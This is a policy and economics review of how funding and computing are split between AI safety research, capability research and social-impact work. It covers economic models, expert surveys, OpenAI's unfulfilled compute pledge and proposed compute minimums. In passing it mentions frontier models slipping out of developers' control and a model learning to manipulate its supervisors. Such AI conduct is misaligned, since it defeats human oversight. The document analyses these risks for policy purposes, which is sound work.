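One of the best arguments for the second camp used to be that its work was neglected. Jin and colleagues quote a 2017 estimate that the world spent $10 million a year on AI safety research and about $1 billion on preventing pandemics. Philanthropic funding for AI safety has since grown to more than five times what the Humanity AI coalition pledges per year for work on AI and society. Philanthropists may now neglect social-impact research more than safety research, though universities and governments also fund some social-impact work.

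In the most recent expert study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They expected the most severe harm over the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. This list spans both camps, since false information is a standard example of a present harm and weapons are a standard example of a catastrophic one. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. They counted a loss of $100 billion or a million deaths as a catastrophe, so these answers are not predictions of extinction.

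Opinions like these can become outdated within months. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security experts, closed before a series of cybersecurity incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models. Many respondents said they had recently revised their predictions.

Competition between developers and the centralisation of power are largely political problems that better training methods won't solve. The experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to governments, regulators, standards bodies and AI developers. This suggests a need for governance research, which neither camp usually prioritises and which the 2025 ranking of research areas left out.

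The two camps don't always compete for the same money. If the foundations in Humanity AI stopped funding work on AI and society, they would not necessarily fund interpretability instead. Some projects also serve both aims. Malicious use, the most common worry among O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, ranges from fake videos to engineered viruses. A study of how well chatbots persuade people could help protect an election next year and help developers notice a model that has learned to manipulate the people supervising it.

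## Economic models of how much to spend

Economists have tried to calculate how much money safety research ought to get, which counts of papers and surveys of experts can't show. They compare what another dollar would achieve in different uses. Their answers range from nothing to more than a quarter of national income, depending mostly on assumptions about how large the risk is and how effectively spending would reduce it.

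### Why companies may fund the wrong mix

A company pays for research if it expects to earn back more than the research costs. It has little reason to count benefits that go to its competitors or the public. Suppose a company has enough researchers for only one of two projects:

| | Better speech recogniser | Safety method that any developer can copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million |
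| Gain to the company | $15 million | $4 million |
| Gain to everyone else | $3 million | $36 million |
| Company's profit | $5 million | −$6 million |
| Net gain to society | $8 million | $30 million |

The company will build the recogniser, although the safety method is worth almost four times as much to society. To change that choice, a government would have to offer more than $11 million, enough to cover both the $6 million loss and the $5 million profit the company would give up.

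Social-impact research can fare even worse, because an unwelcome finding may cost the company customers.

Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, turned this kind of choice into a general model. A fixed number of scientists can work on either of two technologies, and they go where their inventions will earn the most. The market then puts too much effort into technologies that harm outsiders, because inventors don't pay for the harm. It also favours technologies with high markups, meaning that they sell for far more than they cost to make. The model gives the size of the error:

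best ratio / market ratio = [(*μ*₁/*μ*₂) × (1 + *μ*₂)/(1 + *μ*₁) × (1 − *τ*₂)/(1 − *τ*₁)]^(*σ*/(1 − *δσ*))

Each ratio measures how advanced technology 2 is relative to technology 1. *μ* denotes the markups, and *τ* is the harm to outsiders relative to what the technology adds to output. *σ* measures how easily the economy can replace one technology's workers with the other's, and *δ* measures how much past progress in a field makes further progress there easier.

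Suppose the markups are equal, technology 2 does harm worth a fifth of what it adds to output, technology 1 does none, and *σ* is 1.5. If past progress gives no advantage (*δ* = 0), the best ratio is 72% of the market ratio. With a moderate advantage (*δ* = 0.3), it is 54%. The market therefore misallocates research more when a field can build on its own lead, as capability research probably can.

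Acemoglu estimated the model for automation, health care and energy, and found sizeable distortions in all three, but did not estimate it for AI safety. The closest comparison may be medicine, where American patents reward treatments for late-stage cancer better than prevention, and drug research focuses heavily on late-stage treatments. Safety research, like prevention, is hard to sell because it succeeds when something bad doesn't happen.

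Acemoglu also thinks prestige distorts AI research. Many researchers most admire systems that do a task as well as people, which favours automation over tools that help workers do their jobs.

Governments have often failed to pick winning technologies, and some writers conclude that governments should not steer research at all. Acemoglu replies that officials can correct for harm and markups without guessing which technology will succeed. Correcting for harm is easier with carbon emissions, which officials can measure, than with an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened.

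Companies have selfish reasons to pay for some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice damages the agency's reputation, and competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates reflect only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic replies, but not catastrophes.

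The market probably underfunds exploratory research most. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that such research has high upfront costs and that others can use many of its findings, which is the standard argument for public research grants. Companies have a much stronger incentive to refine the safeguards on products they already sell.

Whether safety money is new or taken from other spending can also matter. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that choose how much AI capacity to build and how much to spend on verifying what their AI does. In the model, if all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly cancels the gain in safety. A small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to verification can still make people better off. Verification is closer to an operating cost than to research,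 so this is only indirect evidence about research budgets.

### When a small share is enough

These arguments suggest that the market underfunds some safety research, but whether more money is justified depends on the marginal return, which is the benefit from the next dollar. If a dollar would do more good in safety research than in capability research, moving it to safety helps, regardless of the share safety already has. Funding is best split when the marginal returns are equal.

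Suppose the benefit from each field grows with the square root of its budget, so that quadrupling the budget doubles the benefit. Let *a* be the benefit each field would produce from the same budget. The best split is then:

safety spending / capability spending = (*a* for safety / *a* for capabilities)²

Safety research should get 2% of funding if it would produce a seventh as much benefit as capability research from the same budget, 8.3% if it would produce three-tenths as much, and half if the two would be equally productive. The two most quoted figures for safety research's share of papers, 2% and 8.3%, could therefore each be a sensible share of spending or far too low.

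The average return can also mislead. A field whose first few projects prevented disasters has a high average return even if it has no good projects left to fund.

### Jones's choice between consumption and survival

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tried to find the point at which another dollar of risk reduction stops being worth its cost. The model has a typical person who divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. After a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone, with probability *δ*(*x*), or the danger passes. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

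*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing that comes from consumption now, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and *β* discounts the future. At the best choice, a dollar does as much good in one use as in the other:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*

The left side is the wellbeing lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the reduction in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the future it protects. Economists call this a first-order condition. If *s* is the share of income spent on reducing risk, Jones shows that the condition is equivalent to:

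*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

For a rough answer, Jones used these inputs:

- **Effectiveness, 0.01.** Spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level.
- **Risk, 1%.** This is the chance of extinction over the next two decades.
- **Value of life, 180.** American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, which is roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

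The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so it could be worth spending about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

In the full model's baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk of extinction. Each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk that is left. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
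|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
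| Future people count as much as one more present-day population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The jump from 1.8% to 15.8% comes from a different assumption about effectiveness. At the baseline optimum, spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.275% of its level, which makes the money 27.5 times as effective as in the rough calculation. Jones did not estimate effectiveness from evidence about safety work in either case. Greater effectiveness can also lower the optimal budget. If spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk, the optimum would fall to 12.5%, because society could buy most of the available safety for less.

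### When the answer is zero

The best amount is zero if even the first dollar does more good as consumption. Jones gives an approximate test for this:

share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes × years × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline it is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1. The left side would fall to 0.6 if the spending were a fifth as effective, or to 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1%. Both values are below 1, so in either case the optimal spending in the model is zero.

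Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of runs in between. A small change in the assumptions can move the optimum from a very large budget to zero.

These numbers come from the March 2025 draft. The abstract of Jones's published chapter keeps the main conclusion that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, but it places the risks over "the next decade or two", while the draft covered only the next decade. Jones had already softened the wording of the rough calculation between drafts, calling spending of at least 1.8% "likely optimal" in January 2025 and writing that it "could be optimal" in March.

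According to Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times the philanthropic safety funding expected in 2026. But the model covers everything that might reduce the risk, which could include guarding AI models against theft, preparing for engineered viruses and inspecting data centres. Neither 15.8% nor 1% is therefore a budget for research alone.

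The model also can't be used to decide how to divide research between safety and capabilities, because it takes AI progress as given and the money for safety comes out of consumption.

### What asteroids suggest about the value of life

Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without the longtermist view that the distant future should dominate such decisions.

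In practice, governments seem to value survival much less than these calculations assume. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, examined American spending on asteroid defence, another protection against a rare disaster that could kill everyone. A generous estimate of the cost is $3 billion. Chevalier guessed that this lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million people, the implied value of a life is:

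$3 billion / (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $0.75 million

That is a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses after allowing for the ten years before the danger arrives. With the lower value, the left side of the test above falls from 3 to 0.3, and the baseline recommendation drops from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

People may care more about extinction than low spending suggests. Chevalier suggests that the public may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may wait for others to pay. Free-riding could be worse with AI, because a country that restrains its own developers gives up income while other countries share the gain in safety. Chevalier still accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk.

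### How Gan's laboratory divides its computing

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company splits its computing power between capabilities and safety. It covers a "takeoff period" from a milestone called Automated Coder to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, and the company's computing power doubles every six months. The company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

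The catastrophe in this model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its monthly risk, or hazard, is:

hazard = (danger from having the current model + danger from making it stronger) × e^(−*S*)

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers every later hazard. Adding up the hazard over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

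*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper, gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and makes the probability of catastrophe about 11%.

More safety computing builds knowledge faster, but with diminishing returns:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety's share / 5%)

Without any dedicated computing, the company would still learn at half of full speed, because it also learns in other ways, such as by studying the models it has deployed. Raising safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.

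The 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In the same example, the risk is 40% if developers must first make a convincing case that their systems are safe. Gan treated this requirement as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, and set the productivity of safety research to match. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another companion paper, calls this step a modelling assumption.

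A regulator then asks the company to do more safety research. In the main case, customers may lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, about 2.1 months' worth. These are the results if all the extra safety computing comes from customers:

| Safety's share of computing | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
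| 25.8% early on, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, then falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

Timing accounts for more than a quarter of the improvement. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and customers lose less when computing is taken from them early, because the models are weaker and there is less computing to take.

If the risk at full speed is 25%, the best of these policies lowers it to about 14%. In both cases, cumulative hazard falls by just under half. The model is therefore more informative about the proportion of the danger that safety research could remove than about how large the danger is, and even that proportion depends on how productive the research is assumed to be.

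### Who gives up the computing

A company can take the extra computing for safety from customers, which leaves the pace of capability research unchanged, or from capability research, which slows AI down. Slowing AI down improves safety by giving researchers more time to learn before each more dangerous model arrives, but reduces it by keeping each model in use for longer. In the baseline, the first effect is larger, so moving a unit of computing to safety from capability research reduces hazard by 25% more than moving the same unit from customers.

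Slower progress has a price too, because customers wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for the computing that capability research no longer needs once the takeoff period ends. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of computing into safety, starting from a share of 14.8%:

| Source of the computing | Reduction in cumulative hazard | Services lost, share of the takeoff-period total | Reduction for each 1% of services lost |
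|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use the freed computing | 0.041 | 2.1% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if they can't | 0.041 | 1.2% | 0.035 |

Customers are a cheaper source of computing than capability research if they can use the freed computing immediately; otherwise, capability research is cheaper. The two cost the same when customers' share of computing after the takeoff period is 63.5%.

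A larger safety programme would do better to take computing from both customers and capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last. If customers could lose up to 69.1% of their services, taking computing only from them would lower the risk from 75% to 30%. Taking some from capability research as well would lower it to 21%, even if customers could use all the freed computing later.

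Gan also calculates that capability research should give up some computing to safety if it uses more than 64% of the company's computing at the start, however much customers can use later. At Anthropic, at least 73% of computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes from these figures that extra safety computing should come from capability research. But the 73% also includes free users, internal use and safety research, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

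The model includes one company and leaves out prices and researchers' salaries. It represents competitors as a fixed limit on delay. The model can be used to compare sources of computing for safety work under stated assumptions, but not to set a national research budget.

### Guesses about risk

Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones's own baseline is 1%. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, warns that question wording and overconfidence can distort such answers. Jones uses Covid-19 as a benchmark because Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, but AI risk is more speculative.

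One reply is that the case for spending doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the risk. With Jones's other baseline assumptions, any initial risk above about 0.24% justifies some spending. A risk of 0.1% would be too low, and the threshold would be higher for a less effective programme.

Uncertainty can also be a reason to spend more. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, which means choosing the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability. Someone who thinks the risk lies between 0.1% and 5% would plan for 5%. This is a reasonable attitude to insurance, but the result depends heavily on which probabilities count as plausible.

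In Gan's model, the starting risk doesn't affect which source of computing is cheaper. The 63.5% threshold is the same whether the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%. Assumptions about the value of customer services and the productivity of safety research matter much more.

### Money without enough people

More money may not buy more safety if too few people can do the research. If the number of good safety researchers were fixed, doubling their budget might only double their pay. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold), an online post about Jones's paper, asked what the model assumed about how much each dollar reduces risk. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, arguing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI down dramatically. He doesn't expect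 this to happen, because AI is too valuable.

A shortage of researchers is a good reason not to spend 1% of GDP on safety research next year, but a weaker reason not to expand the field over a decade, because people choose careers partly based on where the jobs are. Acemoglu cites research finding that clinical trials for certain vaccines became 2.5 times as likely after policy changes enlarged the market for them. In Acemoglu's own model, the total number of scientists does not grow, but subsidies still work by moving scientists from one technology to the other. If safety jobs attracted researchers from capability teams, safety research would grow while capability research slowed.

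Money can pay for protection that needs few AI researchers, such as vaccine stockpiles. Jones's broad category of mitigation includes this spending, but research budgets do not.

Gan's model leaves out researchers, so it can't show whether they could make good use of three times as much computing. In the model, if the productivity of safety research is below about 16% of the baseline, taking computing from capability research reduces hazard less than taking it from customers. If the company learned nothing from safety research, moving computing to it from capability research would increase the danger, because the company would spend longer with each risky model.

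### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

Some safety research makes AI more capable, as training on human feedback did, and better products bring in revenue that can fund more capability research. The same commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* observed that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of increasing it.

In Gan's baseline, adding a percentage point of a company's computing to safety research lowers cumulative hazard by 0.033, while adding one to capability research raises it by 0.008. By this rough estimate, even if safety computing advanced capabilities as much as capability computing does, the added danger would cancel only about a quarter of the benefit.

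Such spillovers can even be a reason to do more safety research, because they make up for some of the delay when safety research takes computing from capability research. A regulator who had to fix the shares in advance, without knowing whether these spillovers existed, could end up with a probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary in the main case. Without spillovers, not knowing how well safety research works would raise that probability by at most 0.15 points. Gan therefore finds it more valuable to learn which safety projects advance capabilities than how productive safety research is.

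This only partly answers the objection. The model has a single company whose computing grows at a fixed rate, so a safety breakthrough in the model can't attract new investors or help a less careful rival. Those effects could be larger than any effect within one company.

Funders can reduce the risk of speeding up capabilities by choosing projects carefully. A test for whether a model can help build weapons advances capabilities less than a new training method does. Research that companies have little commercial reason to fund also carries less of this risk.

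### The cost of delay

Slower capability research could delay new medicines and other benefits. In earlier work, starting with *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones examined when society should continue or stop AI progress and found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality.

Halving capability research's share of computing would delay Gan's company by roughly four months. If AI would save a million lives a year, the delay would lead to about 330,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.004 percentage points. If AI could prevent all of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, the delay would have to lower the risk by 0.25 points. Whether to accept the delay therefore depends on both how much AI would improve health and how dangerous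 it is.

Safety research can increase without delaying any new capability. Jones's model funds the increase by reducing consumption, and the policy that lowers the probability in Gan's model from 75% to 51% takes computing from customers. Those customers lose services, which for some could include medical research.

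## Proposals for moving money and what happened when they were tried

People who think the present split is wrong have proposed at least five ways to change it: reserved shares of budgets, minimum shares of computing, public programmes, conditions on grants, and prizes. Funders or companies have tried some version of most of them, in AI or in other sciences. The results are mixed, and the most common failure is not deciding in advance what would count.

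### Reserving a share of the budget

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, was published in *Science* in May 2024. Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, according to The Logic.

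The third would cover work such as interpretability, reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities, and defences against AI-enabled attacks. Bengio and colleagues argue that these problems need their own research because developers can't solve them simply by training bigger models.

The proposal includes no calculation to support the one-third figure. Under the square-root rule in the previous section, a third is the best share if safety research would produce 71% as much benefit as capability research from the same budget. If it would produce half as much, the best share is a fifth.

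Unless budgets grew, the earmark would take resources from other research. A company that uses 6% of its R&D computing for safety, as Anthropic did in one week of July 2026, would have to cut its other R&D computing by 29% to reach a third with a fixed total. To avoid any cut, it would have to expand its R&D computing by 41% and give the whole increase to safety. A third of the US government's 2024 AI research budget would have been about $990 million.

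The closest precedent, though much smaller, is the Human Genome Project. James Watson, who first led the project at the NIH, announced in 1988 that part of its budget would go to studying its effects on society. The share started at 3% and reached 5% in 1991, and Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The Department of Energy, which also funded the project, set aside 3% of its part of the budget after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing. By the end of fiscal year 1999, the two agencies had spent about $76 million on this research, known as ELSI.

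The earmark created the field of ELSI research, which has since produced thousands of articles and books. Other countries copied the approach. In 2001 the Dutch government reserved 4% of a €189 million genomics programme for similar work, and Norwegian biotechnology programmes allocate 2% to 5%.

Critics complain that the programme changed neither policy nor the science. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that it looked too much at the social consequences of genetics and did too little to steer the research itself, according to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*. Its early priorities, listed in *We have never been ELSI researchers*, fit that description: privacy and fairness, the clinical use of genetics, issues in the conduct of research, and education. Watson himself said of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked," according to *Grand Challenges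 in Global Health*.

Kitcher also objected that a programme inside the Human Genome Project could not judge the project independently, and there is some evidence for this. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, who chaired the programme's working group, resigned in protest. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy needed limits. After an outside review, the remaining members resigned too, and by 1997 the group had stopped developing policy options, though the research grants continued.

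The complaint about policy is harder to support. *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers* credits the field with several policy changes. A 1991 workshop made genetic discrimination by employers and insurers one of the programme's priorities, and Congress passed a law against it in 2008. But the law came seventeen years after the workshop and many others campaigned for it, so it is hard to say how much the research contributed.

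An AI earmark could avoid part of the problem by putting the money outside the agency or company whose work it examines. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance* proposes this for research on cooling the planet, with 5% of the budget going to independent studies of ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The money would still need political protection. In May 2026 the genome institute (NHGRI) was preparing to renew its call for ELSI proposals (*Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026)), but advisers that month thought it imperative to tell researchers that the work was valued and that funding remained available (NHGRI 2026).

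The genome precedent makes the idea look easier to audit than it would be. Lawyers and ethicists do visibly different work from people who sequence DNA, so an auditor could tell whether the 5% had gone where Congress wanted. A third of an AI budget would include a lot of machine learning work that looks like the work funded by the other two-thirds.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team for this research, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with four years to solve the main technical problems.

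OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got around 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

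Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. The company has since said it still upholds the commitment, which it describes as covering safety work across the company. OpenAI's announcement partly supports that reading, because in it the company said many teams would contribute. But the company also introduced the team and the 20% in the same sentence, and most readers thought the computing power was for the team.

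The wording left more room than that. The pledge was for 20% of the computing OpenAI had "secured to date", spread over four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether this meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Suppose, for illustration, that the company's computing doubled every year:

| Year | Company's computing (2023 = 100) | Safety's share if it gets 20 units a year | Safety's share if it gets 5 units a year |
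|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Even a company that kept the most generous version of this promise would be spending 2.5% on safety by the end. The reported 1% to 2% would fall short of the promise in the first year under either column. It would fit the third reading, in which most of the computing arrives in the last year, but the team no longer existed by then.

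A pledge like this needs four things that OpenAI's lacked: a base that grows with the company, a yearly minimum, a list of the work that counts, and an outside party to check compliance.

### Minimum shares set by law

The AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026 that the US government set such minimums itself. In its example, a frontier developer would have to use at least 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating computing to outside nonprofits.

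The proposal would greatly change how Anthropic divides its computing. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's computing spending in the first half of 2026, according to figures Gan takes from its share registration. Free users might also count towards the 70%, but most of the cut would still fall on capability research, which is the proposal's purpose. If R&D takes 50% to 70% of Anthropic's computing, the 6% of R&D computing used for safety is 3% to 4% of the total, so a 25% minimum would raise safety's share to six to eight times its current level.

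The obvious way to cheat is to relabel. Imagine a company whose R&D computing comes to 100 units, of which 6 go to work that is clearly about safety, 10 to projects that serve both purposes, and 84 to capabilities. The government then requires 15% for safety:

| What the company does | Safety share it reports | Computing that changes use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | None |
| Counts the mixed projects as safety | 16% | None |
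| Moves 9 units from capabilities to safety | 15% | 9 units |

The second company complies without changing any of its experiments, and it looks slightly better than the third. It wouldn't have to lie, because training a model to follow instructions serves both purposes. The customer minimum has a similar loophole. A developer could sell computing to a friendly firm that uses it to generate training data, then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

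The AI Futures Project's main safeguard against companies using the safety minimum for capability research is the publication rule described at the start. A company that did capability research with this computing would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor, so it would have little reason to do so. However, researchers might then keep the company's best code out of their safety experiments for fear of leaking it, and would learn less about the models that matter. The AI Futures Project therefore allows exceptions for code that reveals a model's design. It would also start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted all of it on capabilities, and raise it only if the rules worked.

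A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post raised the more basic problem that no American statute mentions how companies allocate computing. An agency that tried to set minimums under existing law would have a weak legal basis, and Congress moves slowly. According to the proposal, some of its measures may need Congress, but the government could require pacing now with little preparation. The commenter seems to have the stronger argument. Companies could set minimums voluntarily, but Gan notes that the accord six AI and chip companies reached with the White House in September 2026 sets no share for safety research.

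Auditors would also need records that don't yet exist. Anthropic states in its registration statement that it plans its computing as a single pool and assesses it in total instead of by workload. A trial with a low minimum would at least force companies to start keeping such records, which is a good reason to run one even if the 25% minimum is never adopted.

### Public programmes and public computing

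A government can also pay for the missing research directly. Taxpayers bear the cost, and no company has to give anything up.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which mainly tests advanced models, started a grant fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million (then around $20 million). Under the middle estimate given earlier, Anthropic spends that much on computing for safety research every ten days. The comparison is a little unfair, since academic grants pay more for people and ideas than for chips, but it shows why a fund of this size can't change the overall split. Alignment research takes years to produce results that others can test, so any early evaluation would mostly count grants and papers.

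Bengio and colleagues wrote that national institutions overseeing AI would need far more money and talent than almost any current plan gave them. NIST's funding supports their point, since the US agency got little more than half of what it requested for its main AI budget line in 2025. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on ways to verify what developers do. Sharing this work would make small budgets go further, provided the institutes trust one another with sensitive results.

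Public computing addresses the shortage of chips at universities. ICFG, a European think tank, wants governments to redirect investment in computing towards safety research and large specialised models for scientific problems. But users decide what a public supercomputer runs, so unless the operator reserves hours for safety or social-impact projects, most of the hours will probably go to the kinds of research that already dominate the conferences. Reserving hours brings back the labelling problem, though in a milder form, because academics publish most of their work and have no product to protect.

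### Conditions on grants

A grant condition is meant to change a project without moving its funding, whereas the instruments discussed so far move money between projects.

Many funders already ask applicants about their work's effects on society. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared such requirements:

| Requirement | What researchers must address | When |
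|---|---|---|
| Impact criteria at the NSF, UK Research and Innovation and the EU's Horizon 2020 | Broad effects, mainly benefits | Before the project starts |
| University review boards for research on people | Risks and benefits for the people studied | Before the project starts |
| NeurIPS conference, 2020 | Broad effects, good and bad | After the project is finished |

Applicants have little incentive to say that their project might do harm, and funders' forms, which refer to public benefit and societal needs, rarely ask them to. Review boards ask only about harm to participants. Under American rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge. NeurIPS asked about both benefits and harms, but only after researchers had chosen their data and methods. Its ethics advisers looked at 13 papers with strong technical reviews that year. The conference rejected four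 and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revise the impact section or remove problematic data.

A British experiment shows that asking researchers about risk isn't enough to make them consider the wider effects of their work. A research council had nanoscience applicants list any environmental, health or social risks of their projects. Very few addressed environmental effects, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt unqualified to answer. Those who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

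Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review supplies the specialists. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

1. Applicants to the university's AI grant programme submit a short statement with their proposal. It names the main risks to society and explains how the project's design will reduce them.
2. The programme picks the proposals it wants to fund on their scientific merits.
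3. A panel of professors from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology reads those proposals and statements.
4. The panel sends comments, and may suggest a collaborator or discuss changes with the researchers.
5. The programme releases the money once the process is complete.

For example, a team building software to keep students from dropping out might realise that the software would learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep. The team could then recruit someone who studies disadvantaged students and test the software separately on different groups.

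In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. All the large projects and 29% of the small ones went through at least one round of discussion. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

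These results are encouraging for a cheap intervention, but they rest on researchers' accounts of their own projects. Some may have wanted to please a panel they would meet again, although the interviewers came from outside the panel and the grant programme. Nobody compared the finished projects with similar ones that had skipped the review. And 58% is higher than the share of projects discussed with the panel, so part of the effect may have come from writing the statement.

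The review's biggest limitation is that it can't fund anything, so it might improve a vision project but won't create a study of how employers use the resulting software. Its effect also depends on who sets the conditions. The NSF's cancellation of misinformation grants in 2025 showed that an agency can use its control over funding to shut down social-impact research as easily as to encourage it. Stanford's design limits that danger somewhat, because the panel only makes recommendations and the grant programme makes the final decision.

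### Prizes and benchmarks

With a prize, the funder names a goal and pays whoever reaches it. Cuéllar and colleagues propose 18 milestones to guide AI research towards the common good, together with prizes and research centres. One of the prizes, the Rapid Upskilling Prize, would be for helping workers learn new skills quickly. Governments, companies and philanthropists could put up the money.

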